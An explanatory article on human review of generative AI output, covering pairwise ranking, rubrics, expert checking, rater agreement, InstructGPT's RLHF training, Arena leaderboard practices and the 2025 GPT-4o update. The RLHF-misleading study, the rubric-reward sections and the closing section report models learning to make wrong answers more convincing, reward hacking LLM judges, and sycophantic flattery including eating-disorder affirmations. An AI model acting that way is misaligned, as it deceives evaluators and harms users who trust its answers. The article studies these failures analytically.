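# Human review of generative AI outputs: ranking, expert checking and matching the amount of review to the stakes

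## What human reviewers of AI output are asked to do

In human review of generative AI, people judge what a model produces, such as a chatbot's answer, an image, a synthetic voice, a legal brief or the subtitles of a film. AI developers collect these judgements to train their models and to decide which version to release. Hospitals, law firms and studios use them to decide whether a particular output may go to a patient, a court or an audience. Some reviewers are members of the public who click on the better of two answers, while others are physicians or lawyers who check a text line by line before anyone relies on it.

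### Why people have to judge

Developers could often check older kinds of AI systems without relying on anyone's opinion. If a program sorts card payments into fraudulent and honest, a developer can compare each answer with a label that an analyst assigned beforehand. Some generated output allows a similar test. For example, a developer can run a piece of generated code and see whether it returns the right number. But most output can't be tested this way because, as Huyen explains in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, an open-ended request has too many acceptable responses for anyone to list. Two analyses of the same data, for instance, can reach sound conclusions by different methods and differ widely in how useful they are to the person who asked.

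To evaluate generated speech, researchers mostly play short sentences to listeners, who rate each one from 1 to 5. The average of these ratings, called the "mean opinion score", measures only listeners' impressions. In some tests, synthetic voices have scored higher for naturalness than recordings of real people, according to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026). For images, the *TIT-Score* (2025) project trained 15 people to compare two pictures made from the same prompt and answer "left", "right" or "tie".

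### Three jobs, one reply to a patient

Suppose a patient asks a clinic whether a new tablet could be causing dizziness, and a language model drafts a reply. A reviewer can do three different things with that draft.

One task is ranking outputs. In a pairwise comparison, the reviewer sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. A statistical model can use enough of these comparisons to rank many replies or many AI models from best to worst. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* summarises a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues in which evaluators picked the chatbot's answer 78.6% of the time. Picking the better reply doesn't show whether either reply is good, so *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a website where clinicians compare AI answers to their own questions, offers "neither" as a choice in addition to "tie".

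Reviewers who mark against a rubric score each reply on its own instead of comparing it with another. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points. For example, a reply might earn two points for telling the patient which symptoms need urgent care, two for describing the drug's side effects correctly and one for being clear to a layperson. A good rubric leaves little room for the reviewer's mood to affect the score. In *TerraVis* (2026), a test of whether generated images obey the ordinary rules of the world, a picture earns 4 out of 5 if it has a single minor violation and 2 if it has one major violation. Many surveys are looser and use a rating scale without detailed criteria. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, showed 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke University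 Health System replies by physicians and by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and asked how satisfied they were, how useful the reply was and how cared for they felt. The AI replies scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction on a five-point scale. Whoever had written the reply, satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when the survey named a computer as the author than when it named a human, which is a good reason to hide authorship from reviewers.

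In verification, the reviewer decides whether the reply is correct and fit to send. The reviewer checks the drug, the dose and the advice against the patient's record and looks for what the draft leaves out. Physicians on the Duke team did this before the survey began and made minimal changes to the AI replies. The patients were therefore choosing among texts that someone had already checked.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on what happens without that check. Four physicians judged AI answers to 150 real health questions and put 44% of them in a "low accuracy" group. Lay readers who did not know the physicians' verdict rated a sample of the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers, and said they would tend to follow them. Models have improved a great deal since, so the 44%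 figure is a poor guide to current systems. The finding about readers should last longer, because they lacked the medical knowledge to see the mistakes, and a better model does not give them that knowledge.

Expertise narrows the gap between preference and correctness but doesn't close it. When clinicians on MedArena explained their choices, about a third of the explanations concerned depth and detail, and only about a fifth concerned accuracy. However, fewer than one vote in ten came with an explanation, and clinicians who found both answers correct had no reason to mention accuracy. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar website for data analysis and found 37 pairs of reports in which one had the better charts and the other the more correct analysis. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these pairs. That figure is uncertain because the sample is small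 and language models, not statisticians, decided which report was more correct.

### Who does the judging

A rater is a person whom a company or research team pays or invites to judge AI outputs, and who is not assumed to have special knowledge of the subject. A subject-matter expert is a reviewer qualified in the output's field, such as a physician for the dizziness reply. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, recommends choosing reviewers according to the quality being judged. It recommends experts for clinical safety, because others miss subtle and dangerous errors, and ordinary users for satisfaction or perceived helpfulness. Raters also cost less. The TerraVis team paid about eight cents per rating, or roughly $1,080 for 13,500 ratings.

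An LLM judge is a language model that marks or compares outputs in place of a person. It is attractive because it is fast. A person may have to read a whole book to check a fluent summary of it, Huyen points out, whereas a model needs seconds. But LLM judges have their own biases, including a tendency to favour their own output and, in many models, the answer that comes first. In a sample of 500 pairs from DSArena, three LLM judges agreed with the human voter only 66% to 67% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

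### Where in the pipeline people stand

Raters help make the chatbot's training data long before any patient writes to the clinic. They compare pairs of replies, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's outputs during training. Each choice slightly affects all the chatbot's later replies.

In the next stage, testing before release, a panel, preferably of physicians, scores a fixed set of replies, and the clinic uses the scores to decide whether to switch the system on. After that, a clinician may approve each output before use, which can stop a bad reply from reaching a patient. Clinics have tried this at some scale. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies; in the live pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they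 sent. In one pilot, by Garcia and colleagues, 162 clinicians used an average of 20% of their drafts, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. The time they spent reading and writing did not change, although they reported less strain.

In an audit, reviewers read replies after they have been sent, usually a sample instead of all of them. A larger sample gives more confidence but takes longer to review, and any sample can miss failures. An audit comes too late for a patient who received a bad reply, but it can protect later patients.

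Reviewers asked to approve an AI's suggestion are at risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first described this bias in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The team had first built trust with ten correct suggestions and then deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the drop may be a different size in a working clinic. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms of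 the error. In the dizziness case, the first would be sending a wrong dose because the draft contains it, and the second would be failing to ask about a second drug because the draft doesn't mention one.

The most important measure for verification is the catch rate, the share of real errors that a reviewer notices and corrects. If 20 drafts each contain an error and a clinician corrects 13, the catch rate is 65%. Ordinary records omit the errors that reviewers missed, so experimenters often plant known errors to measure the catch rate.

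A missed error matters more when the stakes are higher, meaning that using the wrong output would cause more harm or harm that is harder to undo. The stakes are low for a poor advertising slogan and high for wrong medical advice. The topic alone is only a rough guide to the stakes. The Duke team classed a medication refill as low in seriousness and a possible cancer on a scan as high, but a refill message with the wrong dose could injure a patient, while a clumsy sentence about the scan might need only a phone call to correct.

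### Agreement between reviewers

When there is no answer key, the usual test of reviewers is whether they agree with each other. Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which two reviewers give the same judgement. It flatters them whenever one judgement is much more common than the other. Take two clinicians who each read the same 200 drafted replies and each pass 180 of them, or 90%:

| | Clinician B passes | Clinician B rejects |
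|---|---|---|
| **Clinician A passes** | 165 | 15 |
| **Clinician A rejects** | 15 | 5 |

They agree on 170 replies, which is 85%. But two people who passed 90% of replies at random would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and so would agree on 82% without reading a word. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers actually fill:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

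A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The kappa here is as low as 0.17 because, as the table shows, each clinician rejected 20 replies but they had only five of those in common. A review meant to stop bad replies would therefore stop mostly different ones depending on which clinician did it.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) compares two automatic filters that a technology company was considering for blocking controversial questions. The filters agreed on 87% of 7,795 questions, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.09. Of the 1,075 questions flagged by at least one filter, only 64 were flagged by both.

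When nearly everything passes, a few disagreements can make kappa low, a problem that James (2026) discusses as the kappa paradox in *Counting on Consensus*. An older formula, Bennett's S, assumes that "pass" and "reject" are equally likely, which puts chance agreement at 50%, and it gives the two clinicians 0.70 for the same judgements. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results* (2025) notes that a common threshold for strong agreement is a kappa of 0.60 and that many textbooks use 0.80, but no threshold is universally accepted. It is safer to look at the table as well as the coefficient.

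Low agreement can mean that reviewers are careless. Flat payment per item rewards speed, and long sessions tire people; Kraus and Kroll discarded 6 of their 86 survey participants for failing an attention check. It can also mean that the criteria are vague. Listeners who rate the "naturalness" of a synthetic voice with a foreign accent may judge whether it sounds human or whether it sounds right for a non-native speaker, so *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) tests four wordings of the instruction. Reviewers may also understand the task and still disagree. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that many items have more than one reasonable rating, and that a form which demands a single "yes" or "no" adds disagreement because a reviewer who finds both defensible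 has to pick one.

The remedy depends on the cause of the disagreement. Attention checks and better pay help with carelessness, and clearer instructions help with vagueness. Real disagreement about whether the dizziness reply is warm enough is information about patients, and averaging the ratings loses some of it. Disagreement about whether the dose is safe calls for another expert or a reference book.

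Reviewers can agree closely and still be wrong, as when two clinicians both overlook a wrong dose. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who classified television programmes by violence and worked so hard at consistent labels that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have agreed with them. James notes that tight deadlines can also raise agreement by pushing everyone toward the same superficial judgement.

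A clinic therefore has to consider more than agreement when choosing its reviewers, and it must also decide what method they should use and how much of the output they should read. AI developers, law firms, hospitals, regulators and film studios have made these decisions in very different ways.

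## Contractors ranking answers to train a chatbot

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, wrote fluent text but often failed to do what people asked. It had learned to predict the next word on web pages. When a user asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options without picking one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the judgements of about 40 contractors to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became the usual way to finish training a chatbot.

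The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, or requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used these rankings to guide the rest of the training.

### Choosing and instructing the contractors

OpenAI found its contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked sets of answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers marked from 1 to 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify offensive speech. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgements and an average mark of 6 for the replies, but they made the final choice subjectively.

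None of these tests covered medicine, law or any other specialist subject. OpenAI generally told contractors to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked.

The written instructions for InstructGPT's contractors asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. When these aims conflicted, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness first while collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. In that evaluation, contractors could still favour a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task fell in a "high stakes domain" such as therapy, loan applications, or medical or legal advice.

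For each prompt, a contractor gave every answer a mark from 1 to 7 and recorded faults such as harmful advice. The contractor then ranked the answers from best to worst, with ties allowed. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor rank most sets of answers.

### From a ranking to a score

Each set held between four and nine answers. Ranking K answers implicitly compares every pair of them, which gives K(K−1)/2 comparisons, or 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. This collects many comparisons with little effort, but they are not independent, because a contractor who ranks A above B and B above C has necessarily ranked A above C. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, meaning it fitted its training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. Processing all the pairs from one ranking together solved the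 problem.

The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices, OpenAI used a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A scores one point more than B, A's chance is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%.

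The scores start out meaningless. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high chances to the choices that contractors actually made, and it does so by reducing a quantity called the loss:

loss for one pair = −ln(chance the formula gave to the contractor's choice)

With a gap of 1 in favour of A, the loss is −ln(0.73) ≈ 0.31 if the contractor also chose A. If the contractor chose B, the loss is −ln(0.27) ≈ 1.31, and training pushes the two scores toward each other and eventually past each other. A confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one:

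| Score of A minus score of B | Chance that A wins | Loss if the contractor chose A | Loss if the contractor chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

OpenAI averaged the loss over the pairs in each ranking, so that a ranking of nine answers (36 pairs) would not count six times as much as a ranking of four (6 pairs).

The formula uses only the gaps between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves the gaps, the chances and the loss unchanged, so the rankings don't show how good the answers are in absolute terms. Suppose four drafts of the reply to the dizzy patient all give a wrong dose. One of them is still ranked first, and the reward model learns to score it above the other three, just as it would for the best of four excellent drafts.

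OpenAI set a zero point by shifting all scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged 0. Because the same shift applied to the entire dataset, it can't show that every answer to a particular prompt was bad. The marks from 1 to 7 might have shown this, but the loss uses only the comparisons.

### How the scores train the chatbot

The reward model then replaces the contractors. The chatbot answers prompts from a further set of about 31,000, and the reward model scores each answer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because nobody has to read these answers, a few tens of thousands of rankings can guide much longer training.

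The danger is that the score only predicts what contractors would like. If training pursues it hard enough, the chatbot can arrive at answers that score highly and that no contractor would choose. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the one that had learned to imitate the contractors' writing:

reward = score − β × ln(probability under the new chatbot / probability under the starting model)

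β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that is equally likely under both models loses no points, and one that is 100 times as likely under the new chatbot as under the other model loses 4.6β points.

Even with this brake, quirks in the instructions to contractors can affect the chatbot's answers. OpenAI had told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. InstructGPT was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball into a pumpkin at high speed, and it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the contractors favoured hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference.

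### Agreement and results

Contractors who had produced training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group that OpenAI hired without any screening agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening does not seem to have made contractors more consistent. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement. If chance agreement is 50%, which ignores ties, 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, below both of the thresholds for strong agreement mentioned earlier. Much of the disagreement may be legitimate, since contractors had to guess from the prompt alone what an unknown customer wanted.

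The reward model did about as well as a second contractor would have. In a separate experiment, the team trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the contractors at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of those contractors' choices and 69.6% of the remaining fifth's. The models had learned more than the tastes of particular contractors, although all the contractors worked under the same employer's instructions.

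In the main test, contractors compared answers to prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3 received a few worked examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the GPT-3 with 175 billion.

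The unscreened contractors, who had supplied no training data, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, which suggests that the judges were not just rewarding a model trained on their own tastes. The results also changed little when OpenAI repeated the comparison on prompts written for GPT-3. The original prompts had put GPT-3 at a disadvantage because InstructGPT customers had written them for an instruction-following model.

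The test still measured preference rather than accuracy. The best evidence on accuracy comes from tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the source text. On these tasks, contractors found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. That is a large improvement, but the figures include only the inventions that contractors noticed.

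### When wrong answers become more convincing

If raters miss errors, training can reward a chatbot for making errors that are hard to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They trained two small models with RLHF and asked people to judge answers from before and after the training.

In the reading task, 35 evaluators hired through Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument for that choice. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The researchers already knew the right answers, so they could count how often people accepted wrong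 ones. For a fair comparison, they counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Source of the reward in training | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Rise in overall approval (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: a reward model trained on people's judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Reading: a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 |
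| Programming: the two simplest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 |

After training, evaluators approved more of the models' answers, but the answers were barely more correct. Lower effort doesn't explain this, because evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task both with and without training of the model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed every test an evaluator thought of but failed on harder cases.

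The programming result is less similar to InstructGPT than it seems, because its reward used no human rankings. The researchers had watched evaluators check programs with two or three easy tests, and used the two easiest tests as a substitute for the evaluators' judgement.

The reading result has a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut each story off after a few hundred words. By their estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the story. When they reran the training, the language model gave the same letter, either always A or always B, about 98% of the time. Because it could not learn to answer correctly, it could raise its score only by sounding convincing.

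They then repeated the experiment that used general chatbot preferences, but gave both models the full story, used a newer chatbot and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had produced no improvement. When the newer chatbot was used with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference.

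*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. The team argues that many companies with limited computing power also shorten texts, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates real raters, who have no time to check a long document. The second argument is somewhat persuasive, but the 2024 paper presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention either restriction.

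Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two experiments, so they have not refuted the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models. But that finding doesn't reliably show how often ordinary RLHF produces such models, and the size of the effect probably overstates the risk. The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The dispute mostly narrows the conditions under which this matters. The incentive is strongest when whoever supplies the reward can't check the answer.

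### Raters outside their expertise

A rater can lack the expertise to check an answer even with the whole text on the screen. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report on new guidance for workers at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic who rated Gemini, Google's chatbot. Until then, they could skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise in, for example, coding or mathematics, much as OpenAI's contractors could.

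The new guidance reportedly told contractors, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." They were to rate the parts they understood and note that they did not know the field. They could now skip a prompt only if much of the information was missing or if the content was harmful and required special consent. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the prompt to someone better qualified.

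Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help the company measure its systems. A spokesperson added that the change would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only what they understood.

This defence is partly reasonable. A layperson can tell whether an answer about heart medication is readable, and Google could use the notes to set aside judgements about its accuracy. Whether Google did so is not public. If it combined the ratings without regard to the notes, a well-written wrong answer would be rated higher for its writing without being marked down for its error. This could easily happen, since lay readers in the experiment by Shekar and colleagues trusted inaccurate medical answers.

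Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, summarising a Guardian investigation, reports that Google raters without special expertise were checking answers on architecture, astrophysics and medical guidance.

Ranking is harder to manage with more raters. OpenAI kept its team at about 40 so that researchers could answer questions in a shared chat room. Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors, according to an estimate from a woman who works with GlobalLogic's raters, quoted in The Nation (2025). A company with that many raters could in principle send each prompt to someone qualified, but it would have to know what each rater knows and pay for the specialists.

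### Preference data in 2025 and 2026

When experts are scarce, they can help write a rubric instead of ranking thousands of answers. A language model then applies the rubric to as many answers as training requires. In *Rubrics as rewards* schemes, the resulting mark replaces the reward model's score.

Under the five-point rubric for the dizziness reply, a clear draft that names the urgent symptoms but gets the side effects wrong earns 3 points, or a reward of 0.6. Four bad drafts can all earn 0.2, because this reward measures how good each draft is, while a ranking only puts them in order. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that the usual reward for mathematics, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, is a special case of a rubric reward with a single criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which combining right-or-wrong rewards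 for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone.

The marking itself costs very little. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run in which one of Google's Gemini models did the marking for about $12 in total. The prompts had an average of 7.4 expert-curated yes-or-no criteria each. The trained model's average mark rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the prompts, then fell.

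Developers use the term "AI feedback" when a language model supplies the judgement. In October 2026 Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges. Among their faults, Lagonsin (2026) lists a bias towards long answers, too much weight on grammar and formatting, and a tendency to miss incorrect or unsafe outputs in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. A chatbot in training can exploit any of these faults. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) is one of several recent papers on how to limit it when the reward comes from a rubric.

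Researchers at Meta ran into the first of these faults when they trained a model to write research plans, using almost no human judgement during training (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, 2025). One language model extracted a research goal and candidate criteria for a good plan from each of a set of published papers, and another cut the criteria down to ten. A frozen copy of the model in training then marked the plans. Marking was easier than writing because only the copy could see the criteria. In early experiments the plans grew much longer, because a longer plan is more likely to touch on more criteria and LLM judges tend to give longer answers higher marks anyway, so the team had to impose a strict length limit.

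Meta used human experts only after training had finished. In a 225-hour study, machine-learning specialists compared plans from before and after training and preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the research goals. They made the same kind of pairwise judgement as OpenAI's contractors, but they knew the subject, and their judgements served to check the training rather than guide it.

The specialists also reviewed the criteria and approved 84% of them. Each goal had ten criteria, so on average they did not approve about one or two per goal. If the training rubrics were no better, the model was also rewarded for meeting criteria that a specialist would not have approved.

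## Public votes and user ratings deciding which model is better

Anyone can compare AI answers on Arena, a website that ranks models by its visitors' votes. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. AI companies and journalists follow it closely, so a high ranking is valuable publicity.

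According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Unlike OpenAI's contractors, these voters receive no screening or instructions. But they ask their own questions, so they know what they wanted, while the contractors had to guess what someone else wanted.

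Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026). Across all its leaderboards, which also cover images, video and code, the site had collected more than 82 million votes by June 2026 and had over 10 million visitors a month. The last two figures come from *$100M in eight months*, a post by Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, celebrating the rapid growth of its paid evaluation service. That service's customers include AI developers, so Arena now earns money from companies whose models it ranks.

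### From votes to points

A simple win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore fits the Bradley–Terry model, which OpenAI also used for its reward model, to all the votes at once. It reports the results on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, where every 400 points multiply the higher-rated model's odds of winning by ten. A gap of 100 points therefore gives odds of about 1.78 to 1, or a 64% chance of winning. The gaps at the top of the text leaderboard in November 2026 were much smaller:

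| Gap in points | Example | Expected share of votes for the higher-rated model, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | First place against second | 51% |
| 34 | First place against fifteenth | 55% |
| 100 | | 64% |
| 222 | First place against Granite 4.1 8B, a small, cheap model | 78% |

The model in fifteenth place would still win about 45 of every 100 decided votes against the leader. A difference in price could easily matter more than this gap to someone choosing a chatbot.

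### Length, formatting and tone

Visitors tend to vote for longer answers with more headings, bold type and lists. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang estimated how much this affects the rankings by adding these features to the calculation. For length, they divided the difference between the two answers' lengths by their combined length. A difference of 20 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) therefore gives a value of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20.

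The calculation then predicts each vote from the gap between the two models' ratings plus a weight for each style feature. It estimates the ratings and weights together, so a model that wins mainly when its answers are longer gets a lower rating. Of the style features, length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

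Correcting for length can go too far. A longer answer is sometimes better because it explains more, and votes alone can't show whether voters preferred it for the explanation or just for its length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials.

Tone affects votes too. In a later analysis, Arena had a language model classify the tone of each answer and found that "very positive" answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a 100-point rating advantage. Neutral answers lost to every tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. This analysis has the same weakness as the one on length, since cheerful answers may also be better in other ways.

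### Testing many variants in private

Developers can take advantage of these tastes. Meta customised a version of its new Llama 4 Maverick model to appeal to human voters and entered it on Arena in April 2025. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena then added the publicly available version to the site. The customised version was among the models that dropped in rank when Arena corrected for tone and emojis.

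Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 anonymous variants on Arena in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and that Google had tested 10 in the first three months of the year. Arena published a score only for a model that its developer released, so a developer could test many variants and release the one voters liked best. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

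Every rating contains some luck. If a developer enters several equally good variants and releases the one with the highest score, that score is probably too high, because the variant came first by luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

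Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the best of many scores benefits from this noise.

The two sides disagree most about how much a developer gains from testing several variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

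Some standard statistics help explain the difference. If the variants are equally good and luck scatters their ratings in a bell curve, the expected gain depends only on the number of variants and the amount of scatter:

| Variants tested | Expected gain if luck typically moves a rating by 10 points | Expected gain if luck typically moves it by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
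| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

The 10-point column roughly fits Cohere's identical copies, which had margins of error of about 20 points either way. The 5-point column reproduces Arena's estimate. Luck would have to move ratings by about 65 points to produce a 100-point gain from 10 equally good variants. That is far too much, so such a gain is possible only if voters really like some variants much more than others.

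Luck affects a released model's score less as new visitors vote on it. Arena promised to treat scores as provisional after heavy private testing. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), marks the score of any model Arena tested before release as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes. Until then, even an 11-point gain from luck would matter, since only 7 points separated first place from second in November 2026.

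Even with fresh votes, a developer who tests 27 variants can gain from real differences between them by finding the one that suits Arena's visitors best. Arena sees this as a benefit because, it says, a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Willison thought Arena's first response, on X, avoided the main issue. He argued that letting developers hide their other scores gives them a reason to game the system, and that the public then learns less about how well they build models. Whether the most popular variant is the best depends on how well visitors judge answers.

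Singh and colleagues also found that large companies received far more of Arena's data. Through comparisons involving their models, OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that its calculation corrects for this.

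To test whether such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a rival model on 500 Arena prompts, while the copy that got 70% of its training examples from Arena won 49.9%. The score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the improvement didn't carry over to other tasks. Arena objected that a language model judged these comparisons instead of human voters, which makes the experiment weak evidence about how much a developer could gain on the public leaderboard.

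Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score and limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. Arena adopted neither recommendation. Its 2026 policy lets every developer test multiple variants if there is capacity, and sends each developer its results privately.

### A ChatGPT update that users liked

OpenAI has its own, much larger source of user judgements. According to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. The article credits users' choices for much of the popularity of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It also says some staff had warned that relying too heavily on those choices could make the model unsafe.

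On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The updated model praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report of a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday; the restoration took about a day.

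OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second and more detailed of its two public accounts, says that the update's training added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that an OpenAI model designer also blamed the standing instructions that came with the update.

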